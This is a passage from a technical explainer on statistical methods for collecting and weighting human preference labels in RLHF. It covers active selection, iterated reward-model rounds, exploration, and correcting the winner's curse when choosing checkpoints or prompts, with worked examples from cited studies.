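| Second | 0.111 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

PURE gives earlier choices more weight even when the selection is random, which adds noise for no benefit. LURE removes this imbalance, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has lower variance under a mild condition.

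Both estimates require every unlabelled output to have some chance of selection. If an output has none, both estimates leave out its loss, just as IPS leaves out the reward of outputs that π0 never produces. Many active learning rules always pick the highest-scoring item, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding randomness, for example by occasionally picking an item uniformly at random. If this happens 10% of the time, no output's 1/(Nq) can be much more than 10.

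### When correction makes a neural network worse

Farquhar and colleagues then used the weights in training, which clearly helped when they fit a linear regression to curved data. The active rule chose unusual points, which pulled the unweighted line away from the best line for the whole pool, while the weighted lines stayed close to it. The earlier example of answer lengths showed the same effect of misspecification.

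The results were different for a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that learned to classify handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss without making the estimates noisier, but a network trained with the weights had a slightly higher test loss and somewhat lower accuracy than one trained without them. The patterns were similar with images of clothing, a different way of estimating the network's uncertainty, and a more balanced set of digits, and weighting did not improve the network in any of these tests.

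They explain this by comparing two biases. Active learning tends to choose difficult items, so the average loss on the chosen items is higher than the loss on the whole pool. Overfitting has the opposite effect, because a trained model does better on its training data than on new data. A linear regression hardly overfits, so selection causes most of its bias, and removing that bias helps. For the network trained on digits, the two biases were similar in size and partly cancelled each other, so removing only the selection bias made the overall bias larger.

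This fits the results for digits and linear regression. It fits the clothing images less well. Overfitting there was much larger than the selection bias, so by the researchers' reasoning, removing the bias should have made little difference, but it slightly hurt performance. The experiments used small image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. They do show that removing the bias from a training loss doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

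### Labels chosen for another model

Developers often use one model to choose which outputs to label and another to learn from the labels. For example, they might select outputs with a small reward model and later train a larger one on the same ratings. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) examines when labels chosen this way are still better for the second model than labels on randomly chosen samples.

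Importance weights only partly solve this problem. They restore the correct proportions on average, but they can't add information about regions where the first model selected few points to label. For example, suppose 98% of the data form two large clusters on a line, with a tiny cluster containing 1% of the data at each end. The labels alternate from cluster to cluster. A linear classifier can only separate the two large clusters, so it selects points near the boundary between them. A more flexible classifier could also classify the tiny clusters correctly, but it needs labels from them. In van Tulder and Loog's experiment, the flexible classifier did worse with a small set of actively chosen, correctly weighted labels than with randomly chosen ones.

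Large weights can also reduce accuracy on their own. In another artificial dataset, scattered outliers surrounded two dense clusters. With a pool of 500 unlabelled examples, a classifier with a curved boundary had an error rate of 4.2% with importance-weighted active learning and 2.8% with random selection. With 10,000 examples, the rates were 2.1% and 1.6%. Often a single outlier with a large weight had distorted the classifier.

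Results on real data varied. On a handwriting dataset, actively chosen labels helped one kind of flexible classifier and did little harm to another. On other data, they were worse than randomly chosen ones, and removing the weights sometimes improved the results. Van Tulder and Loog conclude that no selection method can guarantee useful labels for every later model, because any active method has to undersample something. A developer who expects to train several generations of reward models on the same ratings therefore has good reason to choose at least some outputs at random.

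### Choosing preference pairs

For language models, the item to label is usually a pair of outputs. *CoAct* (2026) lists several common ways to choose pairs. A developer can select prompts for which the model's outputs are very unpredictable (high entropy), or pairs for which the model's prediction of a rater's preference is least certain. The developer can also combine the two by first selecting the high-entropy prompts and then the least certain pairs.

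Other methods choose the pairs whose labels should add the most information about the reward model's parameters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many of these methods, including one by Das and colleagues (2025), choose the wrong pairs to label because they try to reduce uncertainty everywhere, even where the answer is already clear.

Suppose the estimated difference in reward between two outputs is 2, with a margin of error of 1.5. The true difference then lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the better output is already known. For another pair, the estimate is 0.1 with a margin of 0.4, so either output could be better. A rule that looks for the widest margin would label the first pair, but Zhao and Jun's rule would label the second. It chooses the pair with the largest value of

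margin of error − |estimated difference|,

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

In one theoretical example, each of d pairs depends on its own parameter. The reward difference is a small value ε for one pair and 1 for the rest. A rule based only on the margin needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data.

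But Zhao and Jun aim to predict the better output in every pair, which may not be the best way to improve a policy. If two outputs are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one makes little difference, yet the rule uses the most labels on these pairs. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final language model.

### Does active selection beat random choice?

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection during online DPO on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The current policy generated several answers to each prompt, and a model judge labelled the selected pairs. Random and active selection had the same labelling budget.

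Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection in win rate. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, random selection won more often on harmlessness. Active selection better preserved the models' scores on general benchmarks, but it made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The extra time might be acceptable if every label came from an expensive expert, but only if the labels led to a better policy.

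Active selection did help one model, Gemma 2B, which sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training. With one judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9 across runs), while active selection hardly changed it. The averages for random selection reflect a few very bad runs, so active selection helped by avoiding collapse rather than by speeding up learning.

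Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because they already come from the current policy, so most of them are relevant. Their experiment tested only one active rule. It picks high-entropy prompts, then takes the pairs with the *largest* difference between the rewards implied by the policy, which are the pairs the policy is most confident about. *CoAct*'s combined rule does the opposite in its second step, so the results provide little evidence about how well it would work.

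The experiment used the ordinary DPO loss, with no correction for selection. The rule always takes the highest-ranked pairs, so the others have no chance of being selected. Weighting pairs by the inverse of their selection probability therefore couldn't have corrected the bias unless the selection was partly random.

In Zhao and Jun's main algorithm, earlier ratings determine which pairs get labelled next, so chance errors in those ratings affect the later data. This invalidates the confidence bound they use. They therefore finish by fixing the list of selected pairs, collecting new ratings for all of them, and fitting the reward model only to the new ratings. This restores the guarantee but requires labelling those pairs twice. The pairs are still unrepresentative, but that matters only if the reward model is misspecified, and they assume in their theory that it isn't.

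*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) corrects for selection when learning which of several language models best answers each kind of prompt. For each new prompt and pair of models, the method estimates the probability m that a rater would prefer one model's answer to the other's. It then chooses a pair to compare, with probability proportional to m(1 − m). If the estimates for three pairs are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their selection probabilities are 50%, 32% and 18%. Limits on the estimates keep every selection probability above zero.

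The method then scores each model using the estimated preferences plus a correction like the doubly robust one, which divides each prediction error by the probability of selecting that pair. The prompts arrive at random, so they need no correction.

Roy and colleagues ran simulations with three or five models and 1,000 comparisons, choosing the first 100 uniformly at random. Their method often chose much better models than uniform selection, though some other active methods did worse. They also report needing fewer comparisons on three benchmarks of real language models. This is good evidence that active selection and correction can work together when the choice is among a few models. It doesn't show that weighting the selected pairs would improve a reward model or a policy trained on them, and the neural network results from Farquhar and colleagues are a reason to doubt that it would.

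### Labels for training and labels for measurement

Bias in training labels may be tolerable because the developer can test the finished model separately. If a model trained on unweighted labels does better on a fair test, the bias in its training loss doesn't matter. A biased measurement has no such check, so in the example with 1,000 outputs, a developer who reported the raw failure rate would give 21% instead of 5.8% and might reject a good model. Farquhar and colleagues likewise recommend LURE for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting to the labelled outputs is no longer an issue.

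The simplest approach is to choose training labels in whatever way works best and keep a separate random sample for measurement. If labels are too expensive for that, the developer can choose the measurement labels actively too, but has to record each output's selection probability along with its propensity. To estimate the value of a new policy, the weight for each rating is then

π(y) / [π0(y) × selection probability].

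Active selection can greatly reduce the number of ratings this kind of estimate needs. In the running four-output example, 1,000 answers from π0 contain about 700 of A, 250 of B and 50 of C. Ratings of A hardly affect the estimate for π, because their weight is only 0.14. If a developer labels each A with probability 0.1, each B with probability 0.4, and every C, they need about 220 ratings instead of 1,000, and the standard error of the IPS estimate rises only from 0.091 to 0.092. With 220 ratings chosen uniformly at random, it would be 0.19.

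The selection probabilities in this example depend only on the outputs and the two policies, so the developer can set them before anyone rates anything. But active selection chooses only among π0's outputs, so it can't add to the 50 examples of C or provide a rating for D.

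## Collecting new labels as the policy changes

A developer who can pay for more labels doesn't have to rely on reweighting an old log. In the running example, 1,000 new answers from π would include about 700 of C, compared with 50 in π0's log.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual procedure as a loop:

1. Sample pairs of outputs from the current policy.
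2. Ask raters which output in each pair is better.
3. Fit a reward model to the new comparisons, with or without the older ones.
4. Train the policy against that reward model, then return to step 1.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tried collecting comparisons throughout a language model's training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons in repeated rounds in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable for high-scoring outputs, which were scarce in the first data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 2 (2023) among later models developed with repeated rounds. More recent research refits the reward model more often, and *PrefPI* (2026) does so in every round, using newly collected preferences.

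### When to start a new round

Too much training between rounds can waste the new labels. In the earlier example of answer lengths, a straight-line reward model pushed the policy to 400 words, where the true reward is 0. If the developer then collects ratings only for answers near 400 words, the new line slopes down, and the policy jumps to the shortest answer, where the true reward is also 0. Ratings of very short answers make the line slope up again, so the policy could alternate between the two extremes forever. If the developer refits the line after each small change in length, the line only has to slope in the right direction, and the policy settles near the best length, 200 words.

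Frequent rounds take more compute if each one trains new models from scratch. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this approach with rounds of 25,600 comparisons. Its online method avoids the retraining by making a small update to both models after every 64 comparisons.

### Combining ratings from several policies

After a few rounds, the log contains outputs from several policies. To estimate a target policy's value, an analyst can treat the whole log as a sample from their mixture. If policy πₖ produced nₖ of the n ratings, the weight is

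w(y) = π(y) / Σₖ (nₖ/n) πₖ(y).

Suppose the log holds 1,000 ratings from π0 and 1,000 from π, and the target policy produces B and C equally often. If each rating is weighted by the propensity from its own round, the IPS estimate has a standard error of 0.036, which is worse than the 0.023 from π's ratings alone. The error is larger because π0's few ratings of C each get a weight of 10. With mixture weights, C's weight is 1.3 and the standard error is 0.017.

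Mixture weights also work when only one past policy has produced an output. But the analyst needs every logged output's probability under every past policy, so the developer must keep the old models.

### Fresh labels or just more labels?

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive, even when the final reward model was trained only on the latest round's comparisons, so the improvement didn't depend on a larger training set.

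However, the developer had paid for four rounds of labels by then, and the earlier labels had shaped the policy that produced the latest outputs. The comparison is with a single round of labels rather than four times as many labels of the initial policy's outputs, so it doesn't show that collecting labels in rounds is the best use of a fixed budget.

Keeping all the old comparisons gave the highest gold reward. A sample from all four rounds, the same size as one round's comparisons, did slightly better than the latest round alone. The initial model was the best starting point for the policy in each round. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds, because the policy couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization. Even with the best choices, the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimization remained.

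Asghari and colleagues compared methods with equal numbers of labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated the raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three methods that sampled from updated policies did much better than collecting every comparison from the initial policy. The best method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of 200,000 comparisons from the initial policy.

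Part of that tenfold saving came from choosing which pairs to label, not just from using fresh labels. The best method sampled 16 outputs per prompt and picked the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extends the curve for the initial policy's outputs to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they tested.

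The online methods also needed a change to the training signal, because earlier versions improved and then declined sharply. If the reward model gives one output an 80% chance of beating another, the signals for the two outputs are +0.3 and −0.3. Adding a small constant, such as 0.05, changes them to +0.35 and −0.25, so training favours the policy's own outputs slightly more than it suppresses them.

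Sampling from the current policy still misses outputs that the policy doesn't produce yet but soon will. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward model's errors near the current policy are directly harmful because they misguide the next update. Their method explores rarely sampled behaviour near the policy, then collects raters' feedback on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. It made better use of feedback than the alternatives on continuous control tasks, but these tasks are very different from writing text.

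### When new rounds reinforce old mistakes

Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining can entrench a reward model's errors, which they call *alignment collapse*. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the outputs it encourages will become the next round's data. In one simulation, the reward model was a small neural network trained on only the latest 50 ratings. The policy first approached the best action, then drifted away as it exploited the network's errors. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and using a larger model could help substantially.

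Their remedy uses the changes in the reward model's predictions at its last update to estimate which outputs would probably score lower after retraining, and lowers those scores in advance. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 817 questions and a model judge. It won 242 comparisons with ordinary repeated training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that corrected the scores using the simulated rater's true preferences won 440 and lost 256, but ordinary training doesn't have that information when it selects outputs.

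### Averages that come out too low

Repeated rounds also bias each output's average rating. Suppose users like an output 50% of the time. The developer drops it if its first rating is bad, and otherwise collects one more. Half the time, the output ends with an average of 0%. The other half of the time, it ends with 50% or 100%, which are equally likely and average 75%. The expected average is therefore 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%, which is below the true rate of 50%.

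The individual ratings are still fair. For 100 such outputs, the developer would collect about 150 ratings, 75 of them thumbs-up. The bias appears in each output's average because an unlucky output keeps its low average, while a lucky one gets another rating that tends to lower its average.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens under two conditions:

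- Other things being equal, a higher average never makes the collector less likely to choose an option again.
- When the collector passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it chooses.

Every option's expected average is then below its true value, unless its results don't affect how often the collector samples it. For example, suppose a developer rates B and C once each and gives a third rating to whichever did better, or to B if they tie. By Nie and colleagues' formulas, B's expected average is 0.108 too low and C's is 0.018 too low.

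This is consistent with the optimizer's curse. In the 50% example, the outputs the developer keeps after the first rating end with an average of 0.75, so they look too good. The average is too low only when it includes the dropped outputs.

Language models usually don't meet the second condition, because training on a rating of one text also changes the probabilities of other texts. When the condition fails, the theorem doesn't guarantee the direction of the bias.

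### Correcting the averages

Nie and colleagues tested three corrections in simulations. In one simulation, the collector chose between two options 16 times, taking the one with the higher average 90% of the time and choosing at random otherwise. The table shows each correction's mean squared error as a percentage of the error without correction.

| Correction | How it works | Error |
|---|---|---|
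| Data splitting | Collect two results each time, and use one to guide later choices and the other for the estimate | 123% |
| Propensity weighting | Divide each result by its chance of selection | 244% |
| Conditional likelihood | Fit the values that best explain the results, given the choices the collector made | 52% |

Data splitting and propensity weighting removed the bias, but the added noise outweighed the benefit. The conditional method left only 1.6% of the bias, but it requires the exact selection rule and extra randomness during collection, so it can't correct the bias in an existing log. The bias also faded as data accumulated when the collector made some choices at random. When the collector always took the option with the higher average, a bias of about −0.2 remained after 1,000 choices.

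Mixture weights don't remove this bias, because later policies depend on earlier ratings. In the 50% example, the expected estimate is still 37.5%. Weighting each rating by the propensity from its own round gives the right answer on average, but only if dropped outputs keep some chance of another rating. If that chance is 10%, a dropped output's second rating counts ten times, and the expected estimate is 50%. However, the estimates are noisier. If a dropped output's second rating is a thumbs-up, its estimate is (0 + 10) / 2 = 5, or 500%.

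### Outputs the policy has abandoned

An output that the policy has stopped producing gets no more ratings, so an early mistake about it can last indefinitely. Most repeated training relies on *passive exploration*, which means that the only variety comes from the policy's ordinary sampling. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail even with only two possible outputs. If π0 rarely produces the better one, online DPO has a constant chance of losing at least 1/8 of a unit of reward in every round up to

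½ exp(1/(8β)).

With β = 0.02, this is about 260 rounds, each with one new comparison. With β = 0.01, it is about 134,000.

The simplest remedy is to choose an output at random some of the time, which gives every output in a short list a known minimum propensity. Choosing tokens uniformly at random would make a language model produce gibberish, so its developer would more likely raise the temperature, but that doesn't guarantee a useful minimum.

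### Optimism

*Optimism* means choosing among options as if each were as good as the data allow. If the chosen option is good, the learner benefits, and if it isn't, the new ratings reveal the mistake. Pessimism, the opposite approach, suits a fixed log because no new ratings will arrive to correct an overestimate.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) applies optimism to DPO. In each round, it compares one output from the current policy with one from π0, adds the result to the log and minimizes

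DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹᵢ)

where the ỹᵢ are the outputs sampled from π0 and α sets the amount of exploration. The added term makes π0's usual outputs less likely, which moves probability to outputs that it rarely produces.

In the earlier DPO example, three trained policies had the same loss but produced the unlabelled output 10%, 50% and 95% of the time. Their average log π over π0's outputs is −1.1, −1.4 and −3.5. XPO therefore selects the 95% policy, while χPO selects the 10% one. Sampling from the 95% policy will quickly produce ratings of the unlabelled output, but if that output is bad, nearly everyone who uses the policy in that round will see it.

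Xie and colleagues prove that, after T comparisons, the best of XPO's policies falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks roughly as

e^(2R) √(C log|Π| / T)

where R is the range of rewards and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C measures coverage by the best possible sampling distribution instead of by π0, so the guarantee can hold even when π0 covers good outputs poorly. It assumes that the policy can represent the optimum and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The objective is also hard to optimize exactly, especially when β is small. In a preliminary test, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

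The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R = 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an output whose reward is 5 lower wins only 0.7% of comparisons, so measuring the gap takes many comparisons. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later methods avoid this factor by measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a separate explorer policy to target outputs where existing comparisons leave the most room for disagreement. A developer could show the explorer's outputs to paid raters and the main policy's outputs to users.

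### Exploring only what the log lacks

If a log already covers some outputs well, a developer can explore only the others. Suppose the developer uses π and wants to learn about D, which has no ratings. Collecting 64 ratings of D would give its average a standard error of 0.05. The table compares three ways of exploring by how many thumbs-up each loses relative to always using π.

| Method | Exploratory answers | Ratings of D | Thumbs-up lost |
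|---|---|---|---|
| Choose uniformly among the four outputs 10% of the time | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Produce D directly | 64 | 64 | 38 |
| Produce D until it is clearly worse than C | About 10 | About 10 | 6 |

The last method is optimistic, judging D by its estimate plus two standard errors. With two thumbs-up in ten ratings, that total is 0.45, far below C's 0.9, so the learner can stop sampling D. This method needs the fewest ratings to choose between D and C, but it measures D's value less precisely.

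*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* uses logged estimates for well-covered actions and optimistic estimates for the rest. For 100 actions and 10,000 choices, the bound on total lost reward for a purely online method is proportional to √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. If the log gives the rewards of 90 actions to within 0.01, and the learner makes 1,000 of its choices from the other ten, the bound for the combined method is proportional to 0.01 × 9,000 + √(10 × 1,000) = 190.

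The first part of that sum keeps growing because the method never collects new ratings for the 90 covered actions and so never corrects the errors in their logged estimates. The method also learns about each action separately, which is impossible for free text. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) has a similar aim for language models. It combines existing comparisons with online exploration to reduce the number of new labels, without needing a list of the outputs missing from the log.

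## Measuring a policy after it has been selected

A random sample of labels measures a single policy fairly, but developers usually choose among several. They label some outputs from different checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) or different prompts, and keep the one with the best score. That score is too high on average, even if every label is correct. This is the optimizer's curse again, caused by chance in which outputs were labeled instead of errors in a reward model.

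Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60% against the current model, and raters judge 400 outputs from each. Each measured win rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.45 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the top checkpoint's measured rate averages 60 + 1.54 × 2.45 = 63.8%. The usual 95% confidence interval around that checkpoint's rate contains the true 60% only about 78% of the time.

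This calculation assumes independent errors. If all ten checkpoints answer the same prompts, a batch of easy prompts raises every score together and doesn't affect which is highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the highest score would average 62.7%.

Choosing the winner still makes sense when the checkpoints differ. If their true win rates had a standard deviation of 2.45 points around 60%, the winner would on average score 65.3% and have a true win rate of 62.7%. Selection would raise the true win rate by 2.7 points, and the winner's score would overstate that rate by another 2.7.

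Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish this overstatement from regret, the loss from choosing an option that isn't the best. If a developer picks a checkpoint that scored 64% but has a true value of 60%, and the best checkpoint has a true value of 62%, the score is 4 points too high and the regret is 2 points. In their simulations, the best way to limit regret was to use all the data and pick the option with the highest uncorrected score. A developer can therefore choose using uncorrected scores and correct only the score they report.

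### Gains no larger than chance

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the leading scores on 14 language model benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The two largest corrections were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models were tied for first at 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

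Prompt optimizers, which propose many prompts and keep the best, have the same problem. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, calculate how much the best prompt would gain by chance. They repeatedly resample the test examples, subtract each prompt's observed gain so that none has a real advantage, and record the largest remaining gain. They measure accuracy on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. On CivilComments, which tests toxic comment detection, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points over the original prompt, less than the 2.7 expected by chance. On MultiNLI, which tests contradiction detection, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, well above the 1.4 expected by chance.

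*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) makes a similar comparison. In one run, the selected prompt gained 1.3 points on 100 validation questions, less than the 2.6 points the best of nine would typically gain by chance. In another, an edit that gained 0.8 points during selection lost 6.2 on the test set. A third run gained 6.0 points, more than chance would plausibly produce, and still gained 4.4 on the test set.

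### Fresh labels for the chosen policy

The best way to measure the winner is to generate new outputs from it, on new prompts, and have people label them. These labels weren't used to choose the winner, so their average is unbiased no matter how many candidates there were. In the example, 400 fresh labels would give an estimate that averages 60%, with a standard error of 2.45 points.

Collecting more labels before choosing a checkpoint is much less efficient. The overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so reducing it from 3.8 points to 1 would take about 5,700 labels for each of the ten checkpoints.

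The new prompts must represent the intended use, and the developer has to report the result whatever it is. If the developer responds to a disappointing result by testing the runner-up, and then the next checkpoint until one does well, the fresh labels are being used to select the policy.

The developer also needs to test the whole system that users will get. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved accuracy on the group that started with the lowest accuracy. They had selected all four using Gemma 3 12B, and none of the gains carried over to two other language models. Two of the prompts made at least one of those models significantly worse.

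### Splitting the labels

A developer who can't collect more labels can use half of the existing ones to choose a policy and the other half to measure it, which is called *sample splitting*. If the checkpoints answered the same prompts, all the labels for a prompt should go in the same half. Otherwise, an easy prompt could affect both the choice and the measurement.

Sample splitting removes the bias but leads to worse choices. In the example with varying checkpoints, choosing with 200 labels per checkpoint instead of 400 lowers the winner's average true rate from 62.7% to 62.2%. The standard error of its measured rate rises to about 3.5 points. The loss was larger in simulations that Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) ran for *Inference on Winners*, based on a job-training trial at 13 sites. Choosing the best site from half the data reduced the average benefit at the chosen site by more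 than a quarter.

*Cross-fitting* repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two measurements, so it uses every label for both choosing and measuring. But the chosen checkpoint may differ between the two rounds, in which case the average measures the procedure of choosing from half the labels rather than any particular checkpoint. It also slightly underestimates the score of a checkpoint chosen with all the labels, by about 0.5 points in this example. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, while the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart.

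Marchenko and Somov used cross-fitting to test whether prompt optimizers were discarding better prompts than the ones they returned. They examined 12 runs on a test of detecting toxic comments in six languages, comparing each run's final prompt with the other candidates it had saved. They estimated the regret in two ways:

- **Naive:** The best candidate on the test data beat the final prompt by an average of 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.
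- **Cross-fitted:** When they chose the best candidate on one half of the data and compared it with the final prompt on the other, the average difference was −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.011.

The apparent loss of 2.1 points therefore came from picking the best of several noisy scores. The largest regret in any one run was 0.068 by the naive method and 0.047 after cross-fitting, but even that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.15). The study covers one benchmark and one task model, and it can't rule out an average regret of up to 1.1 points.

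Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, split the data repeatedly after a prompt search. The winning prompt's score on the data used to select it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. That value is an average over the candidate prompts, each weighted in proportion to the exponential of its score, so a prompt with 40% accuracy counts only 1.1 times as much as one with 30%. This is close to a plain average, so some of the gap is probably the winner's real advantage over the other candidates.

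### Correcting the winner's score

Statistical corrections need no new labels, but they depend on more assumptions. Xu and colleagues' method requires each candidate's result on each task:

1. Draw a smaller sample of tasks with replacement, such as 268 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and find the winner on that sample.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all the tasks from its score on the sample.
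3. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500) to adjust for the smaller sample.

The result estimates how much the real winner's score overstates its quality. When Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of each benchmark and checked them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction assumes that the tasks are independent and the list of candidates is fixed, and it can overcorrect when the real differences between candidates are about as large as the noise.

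Andrews and colleagues use the runner-up's score instead. If the winner scored x and the runner-up ℓ, the winner's score must have been above ℓ, so its distribution is a normal curve with everything below ℓ cut off. Their *conditional* estimate is the true value μ for which x is the median of that distribution:

[1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((ℓ − μ)/σ)] = 1/2

Here σ is the standard error and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Replacing 1/2 with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval. The table shows the results of applying their methods to the ten checkpoints when the winner scores 63.8% and the runner-up 62.5%.

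| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 63.8% | 59–69% |
| Conditional | 61.4% | 46–68% |
| Projection | No correction | 57–71% |
| Hybrid | 61.4% | 55–68% |

The *projection* interval is wide enough that ten such intervals, one per checkpoint, would all contain their true values 95% of the time. The *hybrid* method starts with an even wider projection interval and applies the conditional method within it. This avoids the extremely wide intervals that the conditional method can produce when the top two scores are close.

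The conditional interval has the stronger guarantee, because it is right 95% of the time among the cases where a given checkpoint wins. The hybrid interval is right 95% of the time on average over all possible winners. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that this average guarantee doesn't ensure 95% coverage for any specific winner. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval unless the developer needs the stronger guarantee.

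When one option clearly wins, the conditional and hybrid corrections barely change its estimate. In the real job-training trial, the best site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a follow-up at 12 other sites found an average loss of $1,135. Correcting for selection changed the original estimate by at most $3, so selection alone couldn't explain the disappointing follow-up.

These methods require approximately normal estimates and a known selection rule. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that the hybrid method needs a known or estimable covariance, and that its interval never fully shrinks to the ordinary interval, even when the winner is obvious. Berman and colleagues warn that bias corrections can add so much noise that a developer can't tell whether the winner is better than the current policy.

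### Shrinkage based on past experiments

A developer can also shrink the winner's score, using earlier experiments to judge how large an effect is likely to be. If past effects averaged zero and had a variance of τ, the earlier shrinkage formula multiplies a measured effect x by τ / (τ + σ²). This method, called *global shrinkage*, works badly if the true effects don't follow the assumed normal distribution. In simulations based on data about neighbourhoods and economic mobility, Andrews and colleagues tested a similar method and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

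*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Meta that shrinks large effects less. It replaces τ with (x² + τ)/4. When τ and σ are both 1, global shrinkage reduces measured gains of 2 and 8 points to 1.0 and 4.0, while the hybrid version reduces them to 1.1 and 7.5.

In simulations, global shrinkage removed the bias on average, and its intervals had the right coverage when its assumptions were correct. The hybrid version's coverage fell as noise increased, though more slowly than that of uncorrected estimates. But the hybrid performed much better than global shrinkage when the assumed average effect was wrong or very large effects were more common than expected. When selection also depended on a second metric, the hybrid had less bias than global shrinkage, but its intervals were too wide and its mean squared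 error was higher.

The researchers also tested the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average absolute difference between the estimate and the repeat result was 0.00128 without correction, 0.00112 with global shrinkage and 0.00101 with the hybrid version, which is 21% lower than without correction. Interval coverage was about right for all three methods, so the evidence that the hybrid version improves coverage comes from the simulations.

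A developer can use this approach only with a good record of comparable past experiments. Mudd and colleagues also point out that shrinkage isn't enough if a team tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the successful results.

### How many labels a comparison needs

A yes-or-no label with an 80% approval rate has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With n independent labels for each of two policies, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.16 / n). A standard error of 0.01 requires 3,200 labels per policy, and halving it to 0.005 requires 12,800.

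A standard error of 0.01 gives a 95% interval of about ±2 percentage points. If the true difference were 2 points, a comparison of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would require about 6,300 labels per policy. Using the same prompts for both policies can reduce the number of labels needed. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two labels for each prompt, 1,600 labels per policy would give a standard error of 0.01.

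### Why the training reward model can't be the judge

Scoring the policy with the reward model would be far cheaper than collecting human labels, but training has already pushed the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Fresh outputs remove the luck of a particular sample but not the reward model's errors. In the earlier example of answer lengths, a million new 400-word answers would still average a score of 1.21, although their true reward is 0. Sample splitting wouldn't help either, because the same error would appear in both halves.

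A closely related reward model, such as one trained on the same comparisons or built from the same language model, probably has a milder version of this problem. In the earlier best-of-16 example with equally noisy scores, the winner scored 2.5 but was worth 1.25. If a second reward model had errors of the same size with a correlation of 0.8, it would overrate the winner by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 and score it 2.25. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about benchmark questions, which no longer serve only to measure once a search has used them.

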